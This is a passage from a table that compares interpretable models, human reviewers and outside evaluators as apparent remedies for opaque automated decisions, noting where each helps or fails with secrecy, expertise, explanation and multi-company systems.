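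| Interpretable model | No help if the formula is secret | Helps a great deal | Removes the problem where such a model is good enough | No help |
| Human reviewer | The customer still sees nothing | The reviewer supplies the knowledge | May catch wrong results, but cannot explain them | Helps only if the reviewer can question the other companies |
| Outside evaluator | Helps, within the limits on publishing | Experts judge on the public's behalf | Some help, where evaluators can study the model's internals | Little help from inside a single company |
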